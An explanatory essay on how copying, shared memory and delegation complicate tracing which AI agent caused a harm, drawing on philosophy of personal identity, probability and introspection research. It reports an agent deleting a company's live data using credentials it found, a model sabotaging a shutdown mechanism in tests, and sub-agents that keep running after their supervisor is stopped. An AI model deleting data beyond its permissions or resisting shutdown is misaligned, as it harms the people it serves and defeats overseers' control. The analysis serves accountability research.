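# How cloning, copied memory and delegation make it hard to say which AI agent did what

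## What is being asked when someone asks which AI agent did it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps. It picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a database connection, and uses the result to pick the next action, often with nobody watching. When an agent does damage, somebody has to work out where it came from. Specialists use the term attribution for tracing an outcome back to the agents whose actions produced it, and to the people or organisations those agents were working for.

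With a single agent, attribution is mostly a matter of keeping records. It becomes difficult when several agents affect one another, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government. It is harder still because an operator can copy a running agent, and an agent can start work with notes another agent left behind or pass its task to a further agent. So the process that carried out a harmful step is often only one of several that somebody could reasonably call its source.

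Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that "Which AI Did It?" is the first question to answer after an AI causes harm, before anyone can be held accountable. This question combines three separate ones, though it sounds like a request for a name. Evidence that answers one of them may not help answer the others.

### What an agent consists of

A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine what text comes out for the text that goes in. Many processes can run the same model at once, and each is an instance with its own context and history. More ordinary software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and turns the results back into input. When Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" something, they mean only that the output is of a kind people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

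Context is the text and data a model is given to produce its next output. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how software assembles the context for a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The software gathers descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, fetches the user's location from memory, and may add the chat so far and the user's preferences. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

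A memory store is a set of files or a database that an agent writes to and that the same agent or others can read later. It outlasts any one instance. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes systems in which an agent automatically loads its memory files into every new session. A sentence that one instance saved on Monday can therefore affect what an instance started on Friday does.

Tools let an agent act, and credentials determine what its actions can reach. *MalTool* (2026) counts usernames, passwords and API keys (strings that programs use in place of passwords) among the lasting parts of an agent system, and these are often in a file on the user's device. Credentials are important for attribution because an outside service may receive only the credential, with no information about the process that used it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent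 acts.

### The deleted table

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to tidy its database. An operator then starts three instances of the agent, A, B and C, from one saved state (the stored context, files and memory from which an instance can start again). All three inherit a note from an earlier session, in which another agent wrote that a certain table is unused.

A, B and C each plan to delete the table. B assigns the job to another agent, S (a sub-agent), which deletes the table before A or C gets to it. But the note was wrong, and the table was in use. The company's engineers find the deletion in the log, recorded under an account that A, B, C and S all share.

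That last detail is an old problem. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that many of the identity problems with AI agents have existed in identity management for decades. Engineers also could not tell which person had used a shared password. But the candidates are now more alike. Three employees who shared a password would have done different things that morning, and someone could ask them about it, whereas A, B and C started from the same memory and had the same job to do.

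### Cause, identity and answerability

Somebody who asks which agent deleted the table might want to know any of the following:

1. Which process produced the outcome?
2. Which processes count as one agent?
3. Who answers for the result?

An investigator can find the process without learning which agent it was, and can identify the agent without learning who is responsible.

Knowing which process acted may settle little about who is to blame, as a real deletion in April 2026 shows. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. When the agent hit a mismatch between credentials, it deleted a storage volume that held live customer data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more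 than 30 hours, though the data later proved recoverable.

No one disputes which process deleted the data, but people disagree about who should answer for it. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed Cursor and called Railway's failures "arguably worse". Critics on social media blamed Crane for letting the agent access too much, and he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." No further detail about the process would end that argument, because the parties are arguing about what each of them owed the others, not what the process did.

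In the deleted-table case, by contrast, the engineers can know who answers for the deletion before they know whether A, B, C or S carried it out. All the processes work for one company, so this is possible if the company has decided in advance who answers for them. Reid and colleagues recommend something similar, saying that accountability can attach to a system's owner, or to whoever approved its use, so that it does not depend on finding a single decisive actor afterwards.

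California law also separates the question of who must answer for a harm from the question of what caused it. A section of the state's Civil Code, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and other parties' fault. Ruling out the autonomy defense therefore doesn't settle what caused the harm or whether the defendant must pay.

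The remaining question is what counts as one agent. Unlike the others, it may not be answerable even with better records. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. Together with other companies' models, the copies end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. A complete log of every message would show what each process did, but not which count is right.

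The number of agents depends on what counts as one agent. Reid and colleagues treat every running instance as a separate agent, which makes A, B and C three agents and S a fourth. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on rival definitions of what they are, and one of these definitions counts everything with the same weights, tools, access and memory as a single agent. By that standard, A, B and C are one agent. Both counts are consistent with the facts. The instance is the more useful unit for reading a log, because instances issue the commands. Arbel and colleagues want to identify something that legal sanctions could influence, so they draw the boundaries around shared goals. They call this "thick" identity, as distinct from "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human.

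Even after choosing a unit, people may still not know who acted. Suppose the company chooses the instance as its unit. Its engineers now have a well-formed question with four possible answers, but they cannot tell from the log which one is correct.

### The but-for test

The usual starting point for the question of cause is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in the criminal and tort law of English-speaking countries (tort is the law of compensation for wrongs). The test is appealing because people who assign responsibility care whether someone's act made a difference or the harm would have happened anyway.

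Applying the test means removing the act in question, holding everything else fixed and working out what would have happened. PocketOS is a convenient case because there was one agent and one act, the agent's request to delete the volume. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone or anything else was about to delete it, so without the request the data would have remained. The request was therefore a cause of the loss.

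The agent's access token and the lack of a delay before deletion also pass the test. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine with the broadest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the account. Without it, the request would have failed. Railway's API also carried out such deletions immediately, although its dashboard already delayed them for 48 hours so that users could undo them. If the API had had the same delay, somebody could have cancelled the deletion.

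So the but-for test picks out several causes, each necessary but not sufficient alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the garden-variety case of multiple causes, in which the law commonly holds a defendant liable even though the defendant's act was only one factor among many. Liability also requires "proximate" cause, which excludes harms that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. It remains contested whether this requirement concerns causation at all or is a policy judgement in causal language.

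The test is enough for the narrower purpose of finding the process at PocketOS, though, because only one agent is among the causes.

### Where the example stops being ordinary

Unlike the PocketOS case, the deleted table case involves copying, inherited memory and delegation. The operator starts A, B and C from one saved state, so three instances plan the same deletion. The note's author worked in an earlier session and took no part in the tidying. B gives the job to S, so one process sets the task and another sends the command.

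Any of these could occur without the others, and real cases can involve far more agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) were involved in the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What depends on the answer

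The company may have little reason to care which agent deleted the table. It owned all the processes, so it could shut everything down and restore a backup.

To shut everything down, the engineers need to know which processes are involved. If they stop B and overlook S, they may have stopped the wrong one. Reid and colleagues list this as a failure of multi-agent systems, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned. They recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to those it has started, with time limits to stop any that remain. Disabling the shared account is a blunter remedy because it would cut off all four processes' access through that account and stop any harmless work that depended on it.

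Repair depends even more on the answer. Suppose the engineers blame B, delete it and start a fresh instance. The note is still in the memory store, so the new instance and every later one will load it, and one of them may eventually delete the restored table. Correcting the note fixes the problem if the note is at fault, but if the fault is the model's readiness to delete a table without checking, correcting one note will not help with the next. Abdelwahab explains that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface so that all deletions now wait 48 hours. This protects customers whichever process sends the request, and it did not involve repairing the agent or its model.

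That kind of repair is attractive because it doesn't require attribution, but it has limits. A delay makes a deletion reversible, but it can't undo the disclosure of data that an agent has already sent to a stranger, and it leaves the disposition to delete in place. Changing that disposition requires choosing what to change. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. They argue that the policy will not have the effect Anthropic wants if the goals belong to the running instance rather than the weights.

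Liability raises the same difficulty. A customer who lost records when the table was deleted needs a person or a company to sue, so it may not matter whether A or S sent the command unless the two agents have different principals. If S had belonged to an outside contractor, the company and the contractor would each have had good reason to blame the other, and a log showing one shared account would have been consistent with either claim.

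## If an agent has been copied, does it make sense to ask which copy acted?

The question makes sense only for actions taken after the copying, when each copy is a separate process and a given command came from only one of them. Before that, there was only one process. The difficulty is mostly a lack of evidence, because the copies can be so alike that nobody can tell which one sent the command.

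### How copies come apart

Copying an agent can mean different things. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever makes the copy must choose whether to include only the weights, the weights and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone has no record of the task the agent was doing. A, B and C are fuller copies, since they have the same weights and started from the same saved state.

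Two copies of an agent with the same context can still differ almost at once. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The copies have the same probabilities at first, but the software can pick a different token for each. Each token is then added to that copy's context, so the next set of probabilities differs too.

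Suppose, with invented numbers, that two copies each decide ten times whether to check a table before touching it, with a 90% chance of checking each time. They make the same choice on any one decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%.

An operator can turn off random sampling, although small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic may still change the output. The copies would probably come to behave differently anyway, because their tools return different results. If B alters a database and A queries it a few seconds later, A gets an answer that B never received.

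Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, puts this into two formulas. Brunet is writing about AI imitations of particular people, but the formulas fit any running agent:

- output now ~ P(· | state, context)
- next state ~ K(· | state, context, events)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". P gives the probability of each possible output, and K the probability of each possible next state of the agent. Copying duplicates the state at one moment, and from then on each copy has its own draws, context and events. Brunet concludes that copying an agent's state forks the trajectory in progress rather than duplicating it.

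A and B would therefore be two processes even if they happened to produce the same text at every step. The database would still have received the deletion request from one before the other.

A restart is a copy made with the original switched off. Suppose that after S deletes the table, the operator restores B from the state saved that morning. The restored B still has the note but no record of giving S the job. A record of the assignment survives only if one was stored outside B.

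### What could count as the agent

*The Pando Problem*, an essay on what to count as an individual AI, begins with a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree could count as an individual, because cutting one down leaves the others standing, but so could the whole grove, because the trees share their roots. The essay finds no unique answer for the grove or for AI systems. Its candidates for an individual AI include a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, a family of models with one name, a character, and a loose collective of similar AIs.

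The sensible way to choose is to ask what somebody intends to do next. The deleted-table case gives these counts:

| What counts as the agent | How many there are | What this count helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One, if S runs the same model | Whether to retrain the model |
| Instance | Four | Which process to stop |
| Conversation | Four transcripts | Which instructions and data led to the act |
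| Persona | One, if all four have the same character | Whether to change the training or instructions behind it |
| Whole software system | One, if the shared account and memory store define it | Which credential to revoke |
| Group of cooperating instances | Depends on their goals | Whether stopping one process would end the plan |

An instance and a conversation are easy to confuse. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what people talk to when they talk to a language model, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the four options he considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread linking the successive pieces of hardware that serve one conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. *On and Contra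 Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* calls the search for a physical location a dead end.

Philosophers may be unable to settle which copy acted, but an investigator needs to know. Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world, so unplugging a machine may not stop the agent, and seizing it may recover only part of the agent's history. Investigators would do better to look for the transcript.

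*The Pando Problem* explains that the same weights could support both a polite character called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud. A developer could also probably reproduce a character fairly well by training a different model on enough examples of it. So an engineer who hears that "Claude did it" may not know which weights to retrain, and retraining one set may leave the character running on another.

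Credentials belong to the whole software system, and an operator can copy an agent's memory without copying its permissions. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the model and the harness as replaceable resources, and identifies the lasting agent by its stored state and its authority to continue. Two copies can have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, but only the authorised successor may resume as the sole continuation. Under this rule, the company could have named A as the continuation and refused B's requests. But it let all the processes use one account, so every copy had the same authority.

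The cooperating group is the hardest unit to establish because it depends on its members' goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs and take the punishment. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

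There is a little evidence on whether AI models care about their copies as they care about themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was the only copy and would never run again, shutdown avoidance rose among the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The change of prompt is weak support for that conclusion, because the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic.

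It often helps to drop the word "agent" and ask whether two actions came from the same weights and the same context, whether the processes behind them could read the same memory store, and whether training rewarded those processes for a joint result. A's plan and B's plan came from the same weights and memory store, and from one context up to the moment of copying. B and S may share nothing except the instruction that B passed on. If the fault is in the weights, A and C have it too, but if it is in the wording of B's instruction, they may not.

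Two models' weights can be similar without being identical. The models can share the same initial training and differ only in what developers did afterwards. Both may then have a fault from that initial training, even though their weights no longer match exactly.

The number of participants can also depend on economic rules. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates the same scenario under three sets of rules, with sixteen providers of route planning and sixteen exact copies of their planners serving eight customers with sixty-four tasks and only four computing slots. Under one set of rules, the original owner licenses the planner, and a temporary process with no account does the job and disappears, so the copy adds a new competence but no new participant. Every task gets done under all three sets of rules and the same copy leaves the same technical trace, so the rules determine whether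 it counts as a new participant.

### One person becoming two

Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone could copy an agent. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) considered what happens to a person when surgeons divide their brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the original person's character and seem to remember that person's life.

Parfit considers three answers. The first is that the original did not survive. But people have survived with half a brain, so the original would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second is that the original is one of the two, but they are exactly alike to begin with, so nothing could make the original one rather than the other. The third is that the original is both, a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit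 does not think this absurd, but the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. By then it would be "intolerable" to deny that they were different people.

So Parfit stops describing the case in terms of identity and says that the original survives as two people without being either of them. Parfit (1993) later summarized the argument: one person cannot be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, so identity cannot be what matters.

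Parfit uses substitutes for ordinary concepts to describe what does hold. A "q-memory" depends on a past experience in the way a memory does, but the experience may have been someone else's. Similarly, a person can "q-intend" what another person will do and be "q-responsible" for what another person did. These ideas suit copied agents rather well, because an instance that starts from a saved state has a record of work that an earlier process did, and may go on to finish a plan that process made.

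Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, defends a different description, which keeps identity. On this view there were two people all along. Before the operation they shared the same stages (short segments of a person's life), as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. We can still say there was one person before the fork, because Lewis allows us to count two people as one if they have shared all their stages up to that time.

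In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that this does not show that identity is what matters in survival. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the operation and the other lives for years. The shared stage is mentally continuous with those later years, but they belong to the other person. So the one who died had the relation that is supposed to matter but did not survive.

Lewis replied that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it cannot have a wish on behalf of only one of them. It can have at most a plural wish, "let us survive", which comes true in its weak form (let at least one of us survive). This answer seems consistent, but it gives up much of the common sense that Lewis set out to protect, since most people facing the operation would think they were wishing for something more personal.

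Parfit also objected that Lewis counts an apparently ordinary person as two because of something that will happen later, which is like claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. The objection is stronger for software, because on Lewis's view, whether one agent or three did Monday's work would depend on whether an operator decided to make copies on Tuesday.

### Acts before the split and acts after it

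Suppose the original agent renamed a table before the operator saved its state and created A, B and C from it. On Parfit's account, none of the three renamed the table, strictly speaking, though each may be q-responsible for the renaming. On Lewis's account, all three did it, because each includes the stage at which it happened. Neither account lets the engineers attribute the renaming to one copy alone. They will find no difference between A, B and C that explains it, and if a mistaken belief led to it, they will need to correct that belief in all three.

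Parfit's and Lewis's accounts agree about acts after the split. If A later renames a second table, only A did it, however alike A, B and C are. Parfit's kind of continuity runs in only one direction in time, so it connects A and B to their common past but not to each other. On Lewis's view, A's later stages belong to A alone.

Restarts fit this pattern too. Lewis discusses an imaginary insurance scheme that records a person's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. Lewis treats the recording as the moment of division, so anything the person did between the recording and the accident was done by the one who died. By the same reasoning, the restored B did not assign the deletion to S. But it has the same weights and note as the process that did, so every practical reason for distrusting that process also applies to it.

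Parfit's theory of personal identity is easier to apply to software than to people. In the 1971 paper, he observes that nobody believes the question "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer. People resist the idea that a question of identity can lack an answer only when the question is about themselves.

Punishment raises a further puzzle. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a murderer who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty. If only one of them survived, that person would deserve the full punishment. If the mere existence of one person cannot change what another deserves, then both deserve the full punishment when both survive, and the division has doubled the total. Pummer finds that adopting Lewis's view makes no significant difference to this result. Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases fit everyday ethics. Jacob Ross argues that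 they do not, even on views like Lewis's, and Noonan rejects that argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

With eighteen copies, the punishment would multiply by eighteen. This puzzle is about desert, the idea that wrongdoers ought to suffer even if it benefits nobody. Arbel and colleagues instead want to sanction agents to change their behavior, and on that view the right amount of punishment is whatever changes it.

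### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a copy

*How to Count AIs* describes a household with an original Claude agent and seventeen copies. If investigators knew only that exactly one of the eighteen had sent the request that broke into a neighbour's network, they should give each a 1/18 probability, or about 5.6%, of having sent it.

Now they study the request. It is well written, it uses a trick that this model often uses, and it fits the job the user approved. Let p be the probability that any one copy would have produced a request like that. If p is the same for all eighteen, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives each copy

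(1/18 × p) ÷ (18 × 1/18 × p) = 1/18.

Because p cancels, even striking evidence doesn't help the investigators identify which copy acted, though it may make them much more confident that this model was involved.

Investigators can narrow down which copy acted using evidence that some copies could not have produced. Suppose the request contained a password from a file that only two of the copies had read, and the password could not be obtained any other way. The probability that each of the sixteen others acted drops to zero, and the probability for each of the two readers rises to 1/2. If the others could have guessed the password, and each was a hundredth as likely as a reader to use it, the probability for each reader is 1 ÷ (2 + 16 × 0.01), or about 46%. The sixteen others have a combined probability of about 7%. To choose between the two readers, the investigators need a further difference,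 such as evidence that one of them had already stopped running.

Arbel and colleagues mention a similar case that reached court, a paternity dispute in Brazil. A DNA test could exclude almost everyone else in the country, but it could not determine which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

The figure of 1/18 also assumes there were eighteen copies. In the household story, an AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routings, and nobody claims it. If a nineteenth copy might have been running, every figure above is too high. Investigators therefore need a reliable list of which instances existed before they can work out any probabilities.

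After an hour of separate work, the eighteen copies will have different contexts and may well behave differently. Those differences come from what each copy has read and done, so investigators can use them to tell the copies apart only if they already know that history. In the password example, the record of which copy opened the file identifies it, and the wording of the request adds nothing. Arbel and colleagues add that behaviour is also a poor guide to goals, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

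Brunet offers a way to measure how well a judge can tell two systems apart. The judge looks at an output and chooses which system produced it, and the judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|. A judge who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. A judge who is always wrong has an advantage of 1, because they can tell the systems apart and have only swapped the labels. For two fresh copies with the same context and settings, no judge can expect to do better than a coin toss, so the true advantage is zero. The advantage also depends on the test. A judge who can question the copies about their separate histories may do much better than one who sees a single sentence.

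### Identifying the model that wrote a text

Investigators can often do better at identifying the model, a task that researchers call fingerprinting. They can train a classifier on text from several known models, so that it learns how the models differ in word choice, punctuation and layout. If the system is still running, they can also send it chosen questions and compare its answers with those of known models. Developers can plant a fingerprint in advance by training a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, or by adding a watermark, which means having the software favour certain tokens in a pattern that a detector can find later.

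Suppose S runs a different company's model from A, B and C, and the engineers have a one-page explanation that accompanied the deletion. If a classifier attributes the page to S's model with near certainty, that is strong evidence that S made the deletion. If it attributes the page to the model that A, B and C run, the engineers can largely rule out S, and the probability for each of the other three rises from 1/4 to about 1/3. Further analysis of the style will not raise it further for any of them, because the habits the classifier has learned to recognize come from weights that all three copies share.

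The engineers may not get even that far with the evidence they have. A command to delete a table is a few words of database code, and almost any model would write it the same way. A longer text can mislead them too, since a different system prompt or extra training can change a model's style. And if B wrote the explanation and S pasted it in, the classifier would identify B's model, but the engineers wanted to know which process sent the command.

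A watermark could identify which copy wrote a text if the operator had given each instance a different secret key. A detector could then match the text to the key used to watermark it. But this depends on the operator labelling the copies before they start and recording which key belongs to which instance.

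## What does an agent's memory of an action show about who performed it?

An investigator who cannot identify a copy from its writing could ask the agents what they did or read their stored memories. But these memories may not show who acted, because agents inherit and rewrite one another's records. An agent's record that reads "I deleted the table" may accurately describe something another process did, and an agent may have no record of something it did itself.

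### How memories move between agents

An agent's memory of its task is mostly text that software has placed in its context, and the software can give the same text to any number of other instances.

Copying the whole context transfers the most memory. A, B and C each start with the transcript of the agent they were copied from. The chat format labels that agent's messages the same way as each copy's own, so unless the software adds a marker, A's transcript doesn't show where the earlier agent's work ends and A's begins.

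A summary transfers less information than a full copy. Contexts have a maximum length, so the software for a long task often replaces older messages with a summary, which the model itself usually writes. An agent that hands its task to a successor may write a similar summary. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial clone that exists for one task and ends by leaving a "testament" of limited size, so its successor gets only the information that fits in it.

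Agents can also leave notes in files, or write to a shared database that many agents search. A search typically returns the entries that best match the current task, whoever wrote them. In each case, the agent that reads the word "I" may not be the one that wrote it.

### What happened to the note

The note in the deleted-table case shows how an entry loses its origin. Suppose an agent searched thirty days of database logs in February, found that nothing had read the table, and wrote "this table is unused" in a memory file. A quarterly report does read the table, but it hadn't run in those thirty days. The agent left the logs and the thirty-day limit out of the note.

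The file system recorded the shared account as the file's owner and kept the time of the latest change. When another agent edited a different line in March, the new time replaced the old one. In April, the software loaded the file's text into a new agent's context without the owner or the date, and the operator then copied that agent to make A, B and C. Each copy had the sentence as a plain statement of fact. B told S to "delete the unused table". S had never seen the note and had no reason to think anyone had ever needed to check.

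If A, B and C would not have planned the deletion without the note, the note is a but-for cause of the loss. The process that wrote the note stopped running in February, so the engineers cannot question it, and it may not have run the same model as A, B and C. The engineers can trace S's command to B's instruction, and B's instruction to a sentence in the memory file, but they can trace that sentence only to an account that every agent used.

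### Remembering what someone else did

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke tied accountability to a person's consciousness of their own past acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes Locke's account of the Day of Judgment, in which people's consciousness that they are "the same that committed those actions" will justify their sentence. Later philosophers drew from Locke a memory criterion of identity, under which a past person is you if you can now remember that person's experiences. Locke may not have held exactly this view.

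The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* sets out two old objections to the memory criterion. One is that people forget. An elderly woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, even though she still remembered the fine when she was a lawyer. The criterion then implies that the student and the lawyer are the same person, and that the lawyer and the elderly woman are the same person, but that the student and the elderly woman are not, which is impossible. Agents also forget when a summary replaces their older messages. An agent that deleted a table in the morning may have no record of it by the evening, so a missing memory is poor evidence that an agent didn't perform an action.

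The other objection, which Joseph Butler raised in the eighteenth century, is that the criterion is circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so we must already know that someone paid a fine before we can establish that they really remember paying it.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, answered Butler with quasi-memory. Someone who accurately remembers shouting, "from the inside", cannot be wrong about who shouted, whereas someone who accurately remembers John shouting may be wrong that it was John, since it could have been his twin. Shoemaker attributes this certainty to the meaning of "remember", which requires that the person who remembers an event was aware of it at the time. Quasi-memory requires only that someone was aware of it, not necessarily the person who now has the memory. In the stronger of Shoemaker's two versions, that earlier awareness must also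 have caused the present memory in the right way.

Someone can therefore have an accurate and properly caused quasi-memory of an act they did not perform. Shoemaker argues that this can happen only when the causal chain from the act to the memory has branched, as it would if a person split like an amoeba. Shoemaker could treat such branching as something that never happens to people, but it is routine for software, and an operator's records may show when it happened.

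Parfit took up this idea as "q-memory". He suggests that people who knew they could have other people's memories would stop thinking "I did that" and think "Someone—probably I—did that". They would ask whether the memory was accurate and then whose experience it was. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), Jane agrees to have some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain, and wakes up seeming to remember a white church across the water in Venice. Even if Jane has never been there, she can learn from this memory what Paul saw.

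The main objection is that quasi-memory doesn't escape Butler's circle. John McDowell argued that the newer theories of identity are open to the same kind of objection as Locke's. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) replies that McDowell confuses two ways in which a judgement can be immune to mistakes about who is involved. Other critics, including Marya Schechtman, doubt that a memory can be transferred from one life to another. Paul's memory of the church depends on what else he knows, such as why he was in Venice. If Jane receives the memory without that knowledge, she may have only a picture. If she receives the knowledge too, she has a piece of Paul's life that conflicts with her own.

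This second objection seems only to restate the problem with notes, which lose their surroundings, as the sentence about the table lost its thirty-day limit. It has less force against a copy of a whole context, which keeps them. According to *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006), one can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, but not that one did it oneself. An investigator can use this inference without a theory of identity.

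Some of what is in an agent's memory doesn't qualify even as quasi-memory. Shoemaker excludes what a person works out about the past from diaries or photographs, or hears from a friend about an event they have forgotten. A memory file is closer to a diary, since an instance that has just loaded one has read about past acts without having performed any of them.

### Three confessions and one deletion

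In a second version of the example, the original agent deletes the table itself, and its transcript contains the line "I deleted the table". The operator then saves the agent's state, shuts the agent down and starts A, B and C from that state. The engineers ask each of the three whether it deleted the table, and all three say yes.

All three copies confess to the same deletion, although none of these processes sent the command. Each confession accurately reports an act in the copy's history, and that act caused the confession through the copied transcript. The confessions do not help to tell the copies apart, because each copy was equally likely to confess.

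The confessions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the engineers start with even odds that the original agent deleted the table, and that this sentence is nine times as likely to appear in a transcript if the agent did it as if it did not. Three independent witnesses this reliable would raise the odds to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. Three copies of one transcript raise them only to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, because if the sentence is false in one copy, it is false in all three.

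Following Shoemaker, it is useful to ask whether anyone copied the agent between the act and the confession. If the sentence entered the transcript before the copying, it belongs to the shared history. If it was added after the copying and appears only in A's transcript, it may record what A did. The *Personal Identity* entry describes a similar case, in which a machine makes a perfect duplicate of a person and both wake up in identical boxes, each thinking they are the original. Neither can tell from memory who is the original, but the technicians who ran the machine know.

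A shared memory file causes a different confusion. Suppose A deletes the table after the copying and writes "I deleted the table" in a file that B and C also load. B may then say that it deleted the table, even though the deletion is not part of its own history. If A had written "instance A deleted the table", B's memory would have identified the right process.

Shoemaker also shows that a quasi-memory can make acts by different people seem like one person's history. Suppose the original agent checks that a backup exists, the operator copies the agent, and copy A deletes the table. A successor started from A's state will have a transcript that reads "I checked the backup, then I deleted the table". Both acts happened in that order, but different processes performed them. The deletion may have been less careful than the transcript suggests, since A never checked whether the backup was still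 there.

### Can a model tell which words are its own?

An agent's account of what it did would be stronger evidence if the model could tell text it wrote from text someone else inserted. Researchers test this with prefills, in which they write part of the model's reply themselves and let the model continue as if it had written all of it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word. When then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

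Lindsey then added a pattern associated with the forced word to the model's internal activity while it processed the original sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern at certain layers of the network significantly reduced how often Claude Opus 4.1 denied intending the word. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on an internal trace of what it had been about to say, and changing that trace could make it claim a word it hadn't chosen.

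Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used large open-source models to repeat a related experiment from Lindsey's study. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the inserted concept, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and finds that the ability comes from training done after a model's initial training on text.

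In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that models recognize their own writing that don't depend on asking the model. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Five models read answers to the same twenty prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

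Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, whether someone had prefilled its answer. They then replaced the values it had computed and stored for the user's prompt with values from a different prompt. For example, when the prompt was "Think of a food" and the prefill was about haggis, they substituted the values from a prompt that asked about haggis. They tried this on five topics where the model had given a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer was prefilled. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report a prefill that wasn't there on all eight topics they tried.

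Checking a turn against stored intentions could not distinguish copy A from copy B, because a turn that fits one copy's intentions fits the other's equally well. Asvin G. and Lindsey also did not test contexts like an agent's, where the model's own text alternates with tool results and files.

### False entries in the record

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing false memories. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and for each model kept those it answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then altered the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or the conversation history, where they inserted a complete earlier reply that the model had never given.

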